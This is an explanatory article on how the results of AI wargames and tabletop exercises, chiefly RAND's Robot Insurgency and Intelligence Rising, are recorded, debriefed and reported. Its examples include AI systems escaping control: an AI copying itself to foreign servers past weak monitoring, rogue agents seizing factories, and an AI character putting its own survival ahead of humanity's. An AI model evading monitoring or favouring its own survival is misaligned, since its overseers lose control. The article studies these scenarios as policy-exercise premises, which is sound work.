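# How the results of AI wargames are reported to officials, the press and the public

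## What an AI wargame produces, and who hears about it

In an AI wargame, people take the roles of ministers, security advisers or company heads and work through a fictional crisis involving advanced AI. Think tanks, universities and non-profit groups organise the games for officials, researchers and people from industry. Many of the games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A common reason for playing, given in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, is that a game helps to explore a policy problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect.

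Each exercise produces written records and a group of players who have been through an invented crisis. The players talk to their colleagues, and the records pass through several people before anyone outside the room reads them. A reader who then sees "the AI escaped" cannot tell from those words alone whether the organisers scripted the escape, a dice roll decided it, or it followed from a choice that a former official made under pressure.

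### Wargames, tabletop exercises and their parts

The vocabulary comes from the armed forces and emergency planning. Defence Stories' *Wargaming* (2023), a Canadian military explainer, defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without actual forces, in which events and players' decisions affect each other. According to NATO's wargaming handbook, a wargame should have players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. An AI wargame need not involve fighting, but it counts as a wargame because people make decisions in assigned roles and those decisions change what happens next.

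A tabletop exercise is closer to a meeting than a wargame is. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Tabletop exercises* describes members of an emergency team discussing their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. There is often little or no scoring. Organisers use "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely, and RAND's staff call the same sessions games, exercises and tabletop exercises. The label is therefore a weak guide to the format, and a better one is whether the players' actions could have changed the next turn.

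A run is one playing of a scenario with one group. Runs of the same scenario can have quite different participants. Smith and colleagues describe four runs that RAND held in 2025 of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The third run had twelve participants, nine of them junior analysts, and the fourth had only current and former government officials. The team also made small changes to the scenario along the way.

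An inject is new information that the organisers give players during the exercise, such as an intelligence report or a news flash. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains how this works in exercises that test management and command. Controllers follow a list of scenario events to keep activity within set boundaries, and staff in a simulation cell deliver the events to players.

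Adjudication is deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. A referee, a rule or a model can settle this, and the model can be simple. The US Naval Postgraduate School counts a planning table for the consumption of supplies as one. Nobody has a comparable table for whether a company's security team would notice an AI system copying itself to outside servers, so somebody has to make a judgement.

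### Premise and outcome of play

A premise is anything the designers wrote into the scenario before play. An outcome of play is what followed from the players' choices, the rules and any dice.

Robot Insurgency is a clear example of a premise that could be mistaken for a result. In the first turn, players learn of a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn opens a week later with confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Every group receives this news, whatever it advised in the first turn. Smith and colleagues say they chose this premise because they wanted to examine loss of control, meaning a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and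 control is hard or impossible to regain. They concede that it is unclear how the risk might appear in practice. It would be correct to report that the AI escaped in all four runs, but that would only repeat the premise. The players contributed the advice about whom to suspect, what to shut down and whether to work with Beijing.

Suppose that in a different game, one player acts as the AI and has it copy itself onto rented servers abroad. The player who runs the AI company has spent heavily on speed and little on monitoring, so the facilitator rules that the copying succeeds. This escape is an outcome of play, and it reveals something about that player's priorities and about what the facilitator believes monitoring can achieve. The game traces a path from a decision to a loss of control, though it does not show that a real system would escape. Robot Insurgency cannot trace such a path because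 its path was scripted.

Players cannot always tell an inject, which the designers wrote in advance, from a ruling on another player's move. News that an AI system has seized a factory may reach them in the same form either way. Even an honest player's account is therefore poor evidence of whether an event was scripted or resulted from play. The scenario document and the record of rulings are much better evidence.

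### Three ways of playing

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are among the more scripted AI wargames, and strictly speaking they are tabletop exercises. Each takes two hours and needs no preparation from its 10 to 16 participants. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world whose politics otherwise resemble today's. They discuss what it means and recommend a response. The crisis then moves to a second, prewritten stage, in which it usually gets worse. In Robot Insurgency, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

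In October 2025, Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run. An undated RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The page may be more recent, or it may include other games, such as the one in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), which deals with relations between states as they develop AGI. A total for RAND's AI wargames therefore means little without a date and a statement of what it includes.

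An escaped AI is only one of the premises in this series. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion drive for AGI while a US company claims to have reached it already. A second *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the two-turn format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals exploited a fictional model from a developer that the players' own government had funded. The second turn introduced a rival model with equal abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights (the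 files needed to run it). A news report that these officials "wargamed rogue AI" would misstate the premise.

Intelligence Rising leaves much more to the players. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about how AI might develop. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from a Cambridge research centre, mentions five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), four teams typically represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. They play with cards and dice for four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed, and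 that people who play online tend to lose interest or answer their email.

This game also shows that a single finding can mix premise and outcome. The developers observe that a race between technology firms generally emerges, and that firms stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The designers assigned players to rival companies and rival states, so some of the racing follows from the setup. The gap between what firms say and do about safety looks more like the players' own contribution, since a rival firm could compete without it. Each claim therefore has to be classified separately as premise or outcome.

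The third format comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The project calls it a tabletop exercise, but by the definitions above it is a wargame. Participants play the US President, China, the head of a leading AI company and others, and one plays the AI. Adler describes playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people met around a conference table, and each 30-minute round represented a few months. Before making any plans, he rolled dice to determine his character's goals, which could range from values humans share to misaligned goals, meaning ones that conflict with what people want from the system. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

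If an AI takes over in such a game, the outcome has several causes. The speed of AI progress is a premise taken from the forecast, so a player who goes home struck by how fast everything moved has absorbed an assumption of the game. *AI 2027* lists wargames among the things that informed its forecast, and that forecast now sets the pace of a wargame. The AI's goals are decided by chance, though the organisers set the odds. The rest comes from the players and from adjudication, which can be hasty. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a participant who says the game lasted more than six hours wishes that the results of creative strategies depended less on the game master's quick, ad hoc calls.

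### When language models are the players

In all three formats people make the decisions, even the AI's. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* recalls that the consultant Graham Longley-Brown, pressed to reduce his book on wargaming to one point, answered, "Wargames are about people." In a language-model wargame, however, AI models that generate text make the moves of presidents and generals. News stories often call both kinds of game "AI wargames", most conspicuously when the models command nuclear powers, but the two produce different evidence. A game with human players records how certain people reasoned in a fictional crisis, while a language-model wargame records how a certain version of a model responded to certain instructions. Researchers can repeat a language-model wargame at little expense and learn how the model behaves when asked to act as a head of state,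 but they learn little about what a head of state would do.

The line is harder to see when people and AI systems play together. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a platform on which language models play beside human participants, so that intelligence officers can try out AI assistants at low risk. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University set NATO defence attachés against an AI system playing a hostile state in an Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) presents this as a test of whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour, so a headline about what the game revealed about the Arctic would have missed its main purpose.

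### From notes to headline

The result of an AI wargame typically passes through notes, a debrief, a report, a summary, a briefing and a headline before it reaches a newspaper reader. At every stage, people shorten it to suit whoever reads it next.

The selection of material starts during play. In RAND's exercises, a notetaker listens for the issues that decisions depend on and for the capabilities and playbooks (response plans prepared in advance) that players want, including those they only imply. This suits the analysts, who need material that answers their research questions, but a player's refusal to believe the scenario has no obvious place in such notes.

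When play ends, organisers usually hold an immediate discussion with the players, called a hot wash. Players want to know what they missed and how they did, and organisers want to hear the reasons behind the choices before people forget them. RAND builds part of this discussion into the exercise, where the facilitator closes the second turn by asking participants to judge their own first responses.

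Analysts then compare notes across runs and write the after-action report, which describes the exercise, its findings and any recommendations. Smith and colleagues wrote theirs for policymakers, AI policy researchers and members of the public, who want different things from a report. Researchers need to know who played and what the script fixed. Officials want to know what to fund or prepare, and members of the public mostly want to know whether the events in the game could happen. If a client commissioned the game, the report also has to answer the client's question. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) mentions seven or eight wargames a year, mainly for the Army's staff and commands.

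Far more people will read a summary than a report, and for a closed exercise the public may get only a readout, a short official account. A summary can give readers the wrong idea of a game's premise even when it contains no false statements. In the web abstract that RAND published on 22 October 2025, Smith and colleagues describe players who had to recommend a response to "a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents". That describes the second turn, but in the first turn the players did not know who had attacked and spent much of their effort trying to work it out.

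A briefing is shorter still, and its audience wants something to act on. Shamir and colleagues offer suitable priorities, such as agreeing in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Such advice is easily repeated without the scenario that produced it. An official who hears only the advice cannot tell that it came from groups dealing with criminals and a state-backed developer, or judge how well it would apply to an AI system that nobody controls.

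Axios reported on Intelligence Rising under a headline about "seeing the future of AI" and opened by saying that the simulations validate alarm about runaway competition. Further down, the article quotes the developers' narrower claim that a race "generally emerges" in play. It also describes the teams, cards and dice, which lets a patient reader work out what kind of evidence this is, but people who see only the headline can't do so.

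Some accounts skip most of these stages. Adler played the AI and then wrote a first-person essay for the general public, with no analyst in between. The AI Futures Project has reason to welcome that, because a large part of the exercise's purpose is what players learn from it. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* reports that participants found the exercise useful for building their own models of how AI will go. The organisers hope millions of people will eventually play an online version, in which language models could take the other roles.

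## Debriefing the players and recording what happened

After a game ends, players begin to give better reasons for their choices than the ones they had at the time. A debrief is meant to record the original reasons before this happens. It includes the hot wash and any questionnaires or interviews around it. AI wargames have no standard debriefing procedure, and neighbouring fields offer little to borrow. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed academic papers on exercises in cybersecurity and IT operations and found no widely used textbooks or tools for evaluating such exercises. The good practice described below comes mostly from military wargamers and from organisers' accounts of their own games.

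### A debrief in order

In the invented game discussed earlier, a company head neglected monitoring and an AI copied itself onto rented servers. When the game ends, the facilitator tells everyone that they now speak for themselves. Without that step, a notetaker who hears "we couldn't afford to pause" cannot tell whether the player believes it or is still defending the company. The same difficulty arises in Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report that at least one team champions AI safety in almost every game, which they say may reflect a player's own convictions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power, one of the resources the game tracks. Asking the players out of role might have settled which it was.

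Next, each player answers a few questions alone and in writing, before anyone comments on the game. Useful questions include which decision mattered most, why the player took it, and what in the scenario was hard to believe. If a former deputy secretary explains what happened first, a junior analyst who saw it differently may keep quiet or change their mind, and the organisers will never learn of the second view. Written answers are also easier to count than comments in a conversation.

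The Naval Postgraduate School's *The Data Collection and Management Plan* warns that players who take a survey home may return it late or never, and that too many questions during play will exhaust them. Multiple choice saves time, but the school's *Feedback from Participants* points out that discussion-based games often drift into unexpected areas, which makes such questions irrelevant. A few open questions on one sheet of paper are probably the best compromise. If organisers want to claim that the game changed anyone's mind, they also need to ask the same question before play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they saw big changes in players' beliefs, but they class this as an impression and leave the measurement to a separate study with surveys and interviews.

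The group then reconstructs events turn by turn, before anyone debates who played well. This takes longer than people expect because the players saw different parts of the game. In Intelligence Rising, teams can keep their actions secret, and the facilitator resolves those actions privately. In a preprint of the same paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets among the most common events, and say that the victims frequently learned of it only near the end. A team that wrote its account before learning of the theft would give the wrong reason for its defeat.

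Central War Gaming Blog (2020), a site run by hobbyists and practitioners, describes a simple procedure that suits the debrief. Both sides attend, a moderator from outside the team interrupts anyone who strays from the process, and someone writes everything down where the whole room can see it, so players can object on the spot. The blog's agenda of plan, performance, issues and fixes works for a unit that wants to improve, but a policy game needs to spend less time on fixes and more on the players' reasons.

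To learn why players acted as they did, the facilitator asks about one decision at a time and reminds the player what he or she knew at that moment. This requires a record of the game. The Naval Postgraduate School advises wargamers to record after every turn what each side was told and what was actually true in the game. In the invented example, the company head may have neglected monitoring because a rival seemed about to launch, because self-copying seemed far-fetched, or because it was late in the afternoon and the player wanted to see what would happen. The escape looks the same in all three cases, but the third reason would not show how a company would behave. Opponents can also help explain decisions. In one exercise that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, attackers and defenders used the feedback session to find out what the other side had been trying to do.

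Players also need to separate what they learned about the problem from what they learned about the game. The company head might conclude that monitoring is never worth the money, when the designers set its price. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain, for example, that the designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than the players had expected. The designers later decided that the faster pace had been closer to the truth than their estimates, but they learned this from watching real AI development and could not have learned it from running more games. A facilitator can help players make the distinction by asking which of their conclusions would still hold if the rules changed.

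Finally, players check the first written account. In the Naval Postgraduate School's model, the data collectors finish their forms, the team writes a "quick look" report, and the players come back to correct misunderstandings and add results the team missed. Key players then give interviews while the rest fill in surveys. Checking the account as a group brings back the social pressure that written answers were meant to avoid, so organisers should keep those answers as the players first wrote them.

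### Planning the record before play

A debrief cannot recover everything, and much of the record depends on decisions made weeks earlier. The Naval Postgraduate School treats the data-collection plan as the foundation of a wargame's design. The team first agrees on the issues to examine with the sponsor, who commissioned the game. It breaks each issue into smaller questions, and into measures where possible, and enters them in a spreadsheet. After that, it chooses a scenario and players that could produce the answers.

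Suppose a ministry wants to know when its officials would order a data centre to shut down. The recording plan would assign someone to note when a player first proposed a shutdown, what the group knew by then, who objected, and whether the order went out. The team checks for empty entries during play, because games overrun and players have to leave. Interviews can supply some of the missing information.

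The plan also narrows observers' attention to what the spreadsheet contains, so the spreadsheet needs a column for things nobody foresaw, such as a player who thinks the whole premise is silly. Observers can also miss a decision because they are in the wrong room. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of Intelligence Rising found it harder to follow online games, which were spread across parallel video calls and private messages.

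Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* mentions a British government challenge for automated audio capture and transcription of defence wargames. The wargaming scholar Rex Brynen had reservations about it. A transcript would preserve hesitations and exact wording that a notetaker leaves out, but recording might also make serving officials more careful about what they say, which would make the discussion less interesting.

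### What RAND's notes can support

After a RAND exercise, the analysts who watched it go through the notetaker's record to decide which judgements were central to the discussion. The notes are taken during the conversation, so they depend little on memory. They are good evidence that a subject came up and that somebody asked for a particular capability, but weaker evidence of how many people in the room agreed.

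When notetakers write down needs that participants only imply, they are interpreting as well as recording. If five people argue about which power stations to disconnect, one notetaker might reasonably write that they need a list of vulnerable infrastructure, while another might write that they need someone with the authority to decide. Keeping the original remark next to the inference would let later readers judge whether the inference is sound.

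Participants in Robot Insurgency already know who carried out the attack when they answer the closing question about their first responses. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what they would change in hindsight, but not of what they were unsure about at the time. Collecting a written answer between the two turns would record those doubts and take a few minutes of the two-hour exercise.

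Some groups also did what RAND calls backcasting, in which they asked what people could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. This can show a measure's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Smith and colleagues report that in two exercises with backcasting, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into networked products. Players have less reason to think about such drawbacks in the middle of an imagined emergency, when they badly want the switch. However, backcasting encourages players to prepare for the crisis they have just seen, and a real one may be different.

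Comparing notes across runs is the strongest part of RAND's method. About 50 people played Robot Insurgency, in groups of quite different make-up, so a concern that recurs across the groups is unlikely to be just one person's preoccupation.

A topic that players discuss can still be the organisers' choice. All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, but the organisers had withheld the culprit's identity and invited participants to consider the question. Participants in two runs chose to discuss how the public would react. The count of four against two is weak evidence of which issue matters more, because the question of who was behind the attack was already on the agenda. Notes should therefore record whether the facilitator or the players raised each topic.

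The small changes RAND made between runs also limit what a comparison can explain. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes few runs and uncontrolled variables as the norm in wargaming, because resources are limited. In its authors' own language-model wargames, the models avoided war until the authors gave one side an explicit objective, whereas an earlier study had found nuclear use almost everywhere. The two set-ups differed in at least two respects, and the authors could not say which one accounted for the disagreement. An analyst comparing RAND's four groups is no better able to say whether a difference came from the people, the script or the cast.

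### Three facilitators and 43 games

The published lessons from Intelligence Rising are based on the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out and combining expert judgements, to collect them. The lessons cover 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form with the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, any changes to the format, and a ranking of eleven themes such as espionage or military threats. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a refresher document made from that person's own forms. The group agreed to ask what policymakers need to know, which storylines recur, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Each facilitator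 then listed answers alone. In a joint session led by Saeri, they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and named the clusters. The results include the claim about racing that Axios later quoted.

This method can reveal patterns that a notetaker at a single game would miss. Facilitators also know about the secret moves, which most players do not. The three listed their answers separately before the joint session, which avoided some of the pressure that distorts a group discussion.

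The obvious weakness is the reliance on memory. Facilitators had filled in the form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, they had their recollections and, in some cases, a report written for a client. People remember a nuclear exchange better than inconclusive diplomacy, so phrases such as "in most games" are best read as an experienced observer's impression rather than a count.

Selection affects both the forms and the players. Nobody knows whether the 17 documented games were typical, since facilitators may be keener to write up dramatic ones. The players mostly came through word of mouth, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe recurring behaviour among this rather unusual group, and cabinet ministers might behave differently.

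The facilitators' own views are harder to filter out, because the same three people helped design the game, ruled on players' moves, supplied the recollections and co-wrote the paper. One of the paper's five main insights for policymakers is that governments will constantly be catching up with AI unless they regulate its pace or invest in foresight. The paper explains that the game was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then reports that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players' failure to act early enough is an interesting observation, but the rules dictated that companies would race ahead as a result.

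Agreement among the three facilitators is also weaker evidence than it seems. They had exchanged lessons throughout the period, and the authors acknowledge that this makes their reflections dependent on one another. The authors also acknowledge that the facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The preprint's summary gives a more favorable description, calling the elicitation the work of "an independent party". Saeri was independent of the facilitation, but he was also an author of the paper. Having an outsider code the 17 forms before anyone shared their recollections would have provided a firmer check, and could have shown how closely the facilitators' memories matched what they had written at the time.

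### When AI tools read the record

RAND's exercises produce two hours of talk, but a large military wargame produces so much material that its analysts have begun to use AI to read some of it. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (Center for International Maritime Security, November 2026), describes one such experiment at the US Naval War College. The game, Global 21, was a naval wargame for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, and more than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days.

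MAGE, a system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, helped identify findings on the game's research questions from streams of game data that analysts uploaded. The analysts kept these findings separate from those that human analysts had reached, and compared the two sets afterwards. The comparison is useful only if the sets are kept separate, since reading a fluent machine summary first may lead an analyst to find the same things in the notes.

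The tools described the game well but analysed it unreliably. Compton and colleagues found that a tool might record an action without identifying why it mattered, especially when its importance depended on events elsewhere or emerged only several turns later. An experienced analyst knows that losing a ship can matter less than losing the capability it provided. The tools also had trouble combining slides, spreadsheets and typed observations. Adjudicators had reported the same engagement under different names, some using hull numbers and others three-letter codes. As a result, the summaries could be accurate individually but together give a wrong picture of the game.

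The article doesn't report how often the two sets of findings agreed, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. It also limits its conclusions to the particular tools available on a secure network and to data in the form Global 21 produced. It attributes part of the problem to that data. It recommends that every team use the same name for each unit, that a time-stamped entry link each decision to the player's stated reason and the ruling that followed, and that each observation include its author's name and role. These changes would also help human analysts.

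Recording each decision with its reason and the resulting ruling would help in an AI wargame too, although the volume of paper is far smaller. If a company cuts its security staff in the second round and its AI escapes in the fifth, a summariser may report both events but miss the connection, which a joined record makes easier to find. Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, reports that the US Air Force has used a system that captures decisions and evidence so that people can trace outcomes back to them. The article describes the system's purpose but does not include a test of whether the findings improved.

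### How much the method matters

There are good reasons to think a careful debrief produces better findings than a careless one, but hardly any direct evidence. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and selected 14 for close review. Six of these evaluated the exercise itself, and none reported using a specific qualitative or quantitative research method. The organisers mostly held a discussion, asked participants for reflections or ran a survey. These evaluations cannot show whether, for example, collecting written answers before the discussion leads to different conclusions.

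The indirect evidence is a little better. One of the 14 papers studied facilitators' mistakes and found that both their actions and their omissions could hold back a group's progress. The reviewers also state that feedback can take days or weeks to reach participants, which makes an exercise less effective. Another paper proposed that, instead of relying on general impressions, observers score a team's timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness at each phase of its response. This method suits a cyberattack for which the organisation already has a plan, but there is no agreed correct response to an escaped AI that observers could use to score a cabinet. The case for most debriefing steps in AI wargames therefore still rests on experience and common sense.

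### Signs of a failed debrief

The most obvious failure is to hold no debrief. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of course materials, lists this among the common pitfalls of wargame design and advises organisers to schedule the analysis from the start. Long games tend to overrun, and the last item on the timetable is the easiest to cut.

Findings drafted before play are more serious and harder to spot. The same materials warn against games built to prove that a preferred plan works. The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *The Structure of Wargaming* requires findings to rest on data the game generated. A reader can therefore check a finding by asking for the notes behind it. If the report recommends a new agency and no player proposed one or described a problem that it would solve, the organisers probably decided on the recommendation before play. Questions written in advance are no cause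 for suspicion, since a good data-collection plan consists of them.

A senior player's opinion can also be mistaken for the group's. RAND's first Robot Insurgency run put one current or former principal (an official of cabinet-level or similar rank) in a room with thirteen other people. In such a group, "participants agreed" could mean that one person spoke and nobody contradicted them. Notes arranged by topic will hide this unless they also record who said what, at least by role. If the private written answers vary widely but the summary of the discussion gives only one view, either the summary is wrong or the discussion went badly.

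A dozen officials who spend an afternoon on a fictional AI crisis will normally disagree about something, and at least one will usually find part of the scenario implausible. Notes with no dissent or complaints suggest that the facilitator did most of the talking, or that the notetaker stopped writing before the players said what they thought.

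## Writing the after-action report

An after-action report condenses hours of discussion into a few pages of claims for people who were not there. Few of these readers will see the notes, so the writers have to make clear which claims came from the scenario, which came from the players and which the analysts worked out afterwards. Two useful models are the standard form that US emergency managers fill in, which ends with a list of tasks, and RAND's research reports about what players thought they needed.

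### What belongs in the report

The purpose of the game comes first in the report, because it determines what counts as a result. In its account of the Arctic game between NATO attachés and an AI system, the National Security Institute says early that it was not assessing NATO's decisions. A reader who knows this will be wary of treating the attachés' disagreements as a finding about the alliance.

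The premises should include everything the designers gave the players, down to any menu of options. The report should also give the rules. The fifteen attachés, for example, had thirty minutes each turn to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance took no action that turn, although individual countries could still act alone. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. A reader who knows the rules can ask whether a failure to agree came from conflicting national interests or from the time limit.

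Such details also need proofreading. The main text of the Arctic report puts all five turns within roughly 24 hours, but an appendix gives about 24 hours to each turn. Readers can't tell whether the crisis lasted about one day or five, which matters because some participants said the AI's speed put them under pressure.

Readers also need the number of runs, a description of the players in each one, and a list of changes between runs. Without these, they cannot judge whether a pattern came from one group's habits or from a rewritten script. The report should separate observations, the analysts' inferences, and recommendations. It should also state who paid for the work and who checked it.

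Reports on AI wargames would also do well to list some questions that the game was not designed to answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* does this for a tabletop exercise about a cyberattack by a state. For Robot Insurgency, the list could start with whether AI agents could really spread through the world's factories in a week.

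### The emergency-management form

The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) gives emergency managers a common method for exercises about hurricanes, radiological releases and other hazards. The Department of Homeland Security's *HSEEP Volume III* (2007) dates the programme's first volume to 2002.

HSEEP's report form, the *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), opens with an overview of the exercise, including its objectives, sponsor and participating organisations. Evaluators then link each objective to a capability and rate the participants' performance on a four-step scale from "without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Under each capability they list strengths and areas for improvement. Each area for improvement must state a problem without proposing a solution. The evaluators then cite any relevant plan or law and analyse the cause. Solutions go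 in the improvement plan at the end, which lists each corrective action with a responsible organisation, a contact person, a start date and a completion date.

This order is the form's best feature, because it makes the writers establish what went wrong, and why, before they decide what to do. The dates and names also make the report harder to forget. FEMA's *After-Action Final Report* likewise calls for a timetable, implementation assignments and a follow-up schedule. The Texas State Office of Risk Management's *Continuity Council AAR Quick Guide* (2025) advises agencies to schedule meetings to check that the work is done, and to use the results when they update their budget proposals.

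In an example from Robot Insurgency, participants in an AI wargame wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first. They had no ranking, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. An HSEEP evaluator would write that the group could not rank infrastructure by its exposure to the attack. The analysis would be harder, because its writer would have to decide whether no such ranking existed or one existed and nobody in the room had heard of it.

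In an ordinary emergency exercise, either cause would be worth fixing, because the participants usually work for the organisations that would respond. In Robot Insurgency, a junior analyst at a research institute might have played a cabinet secretary. If that player didn't know of a government list, that is poor evidence that the government lacks one.

The ratings also suit AI wargames poorly, because they require a target that participants could meet or miss, and nobody has agreed on one for responding to an escaped AI. RAND has no authority to give a government department a deadline, but it could name the office it thinks should act. A ministry that commissioned its own AI wargame could use the whole improvement plan.

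### Issues, capabilities and playbooks

RAND's reports start from what players wanted, so they don't need a standard of correct performance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) groups its findings into seven issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks. The issues are judgements that the players' advice depended on, such as whether China was involved, and they point to information that officials could start gathering now. The capabilities and playbooks are tools and plans that the players lacked.

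The format suits a problem that nobody has faced before, and it preserves disagreements that a rating would hide. In two runs, participants discussed what to ask of the public during the crisis. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed. Smith and colleagues report that participants reached no consensus in either run, and they do not try to settle the matter.

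The format's weakness is that it produces wish lists. Players do not have to pay for anything, so they never have to choose between a secure telephone network and a team of AI analysts. Their ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues record these ideas without assessing whether any would work.

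The comparison below covers the elements a reader needs.

| Element | HSEEP form | Robot Insurgency report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Objectives and the capabilities to exercise | Three research questions |
| Premises | Two or three sentences on the scenario | A summary of both turns, without the options offered to players |
| Rules | Exercise type and limits of play | A description of two guided discussions |
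| Number of runs | No field | Four |
| Who played | Participating organisations and total number | Numbers by run, type and seniority |
| Changes between runs | No field | A footnote, without details |
| Observations | Strengths and areas for improvement | Issues, often with the number of runs |
| Inferences | A separate analysis of causes | In the same paragraphs as the observations |
| Recommendations | Corrective actions with owners and dates | Capabilities and playbooks without owners |
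| Funding | Sponsor and any grant programmes | Eight named donors |
| Review | No field | Two named reviewers |

Readers of the Robot Insurgency report can usually tell an inference by its verb. For example, Smith and colleagues write that participants in two runs chose to discuss the public's reaction, which is an observation, and then that this "pointed to" a need to track public opinion, which is the analysts' conclusion. A careful reader will notice the difference, but someone who copies the paragraph into a briefing may not, so HSEEP's separate fields are safer.

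RAND does better on funding and review. Smith and colleagues name donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. They state that donors have no influence over findings. Readers can use this disclosure when they consider why RAND chose to study loss of control, though it isn't evidence of bias. The report thanks two reviewers, both from RAND.

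### Who was in the room

The table of participants is the most useful page of the Robot Insurgency report, although readers have to add up the figures themselves. The totals below are simple sums of those figures.

| Seats | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
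| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current or former officials held 17 of the 50 seats, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the first three runs, officials held six of 39 seats, and only one of the twelve players in the third had worked in government. When Smith and colleagues write that "participants" wanted something, they are therefore mostly describing what analysts wanted.

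The surrounding text would lead a reader to expect otherwise. On the officials, it describes former deputy secretaries, lists the departments that received invitations, and explains how the team chose whom to invite, but it has only two sentences on the analysts. The table also puts RAND's analysts in the same rows as those from elsewhere, so readers can't tell how many players were colleagues of the people running the game.

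The text and the table do not quite agree either. According to the text, two groups included senior principals in roles they knew from experience, and two mixed former principals and analysts. Most readers would take this to mean that every group had a principal, but the table lists none in the third run. Both could be correct if one group fitted both descriptions, but then the text leaves out a group. The report also gives two dates for the fictional crisis. The general description places it 12 to 18 months after play, which would be spring 2026 at the earliest, while the scenario summary gives late 2025 to early 2026.

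None of these slips changes a finding, but they show why each finding should be labelled with the number of the run it came from. Smith and colleagues often say that something came up in two runs or in all four, which is more than many organisers report. If they had added that the two runs were the first and third, readers would know that the finding came almost entirely from analysts.

### The main finding and its limits

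Robot Insurgency's main finding is that the response participants wanted depended on who had carried out the attack, which nobody knew in the first turn. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. Participants in all four runs suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

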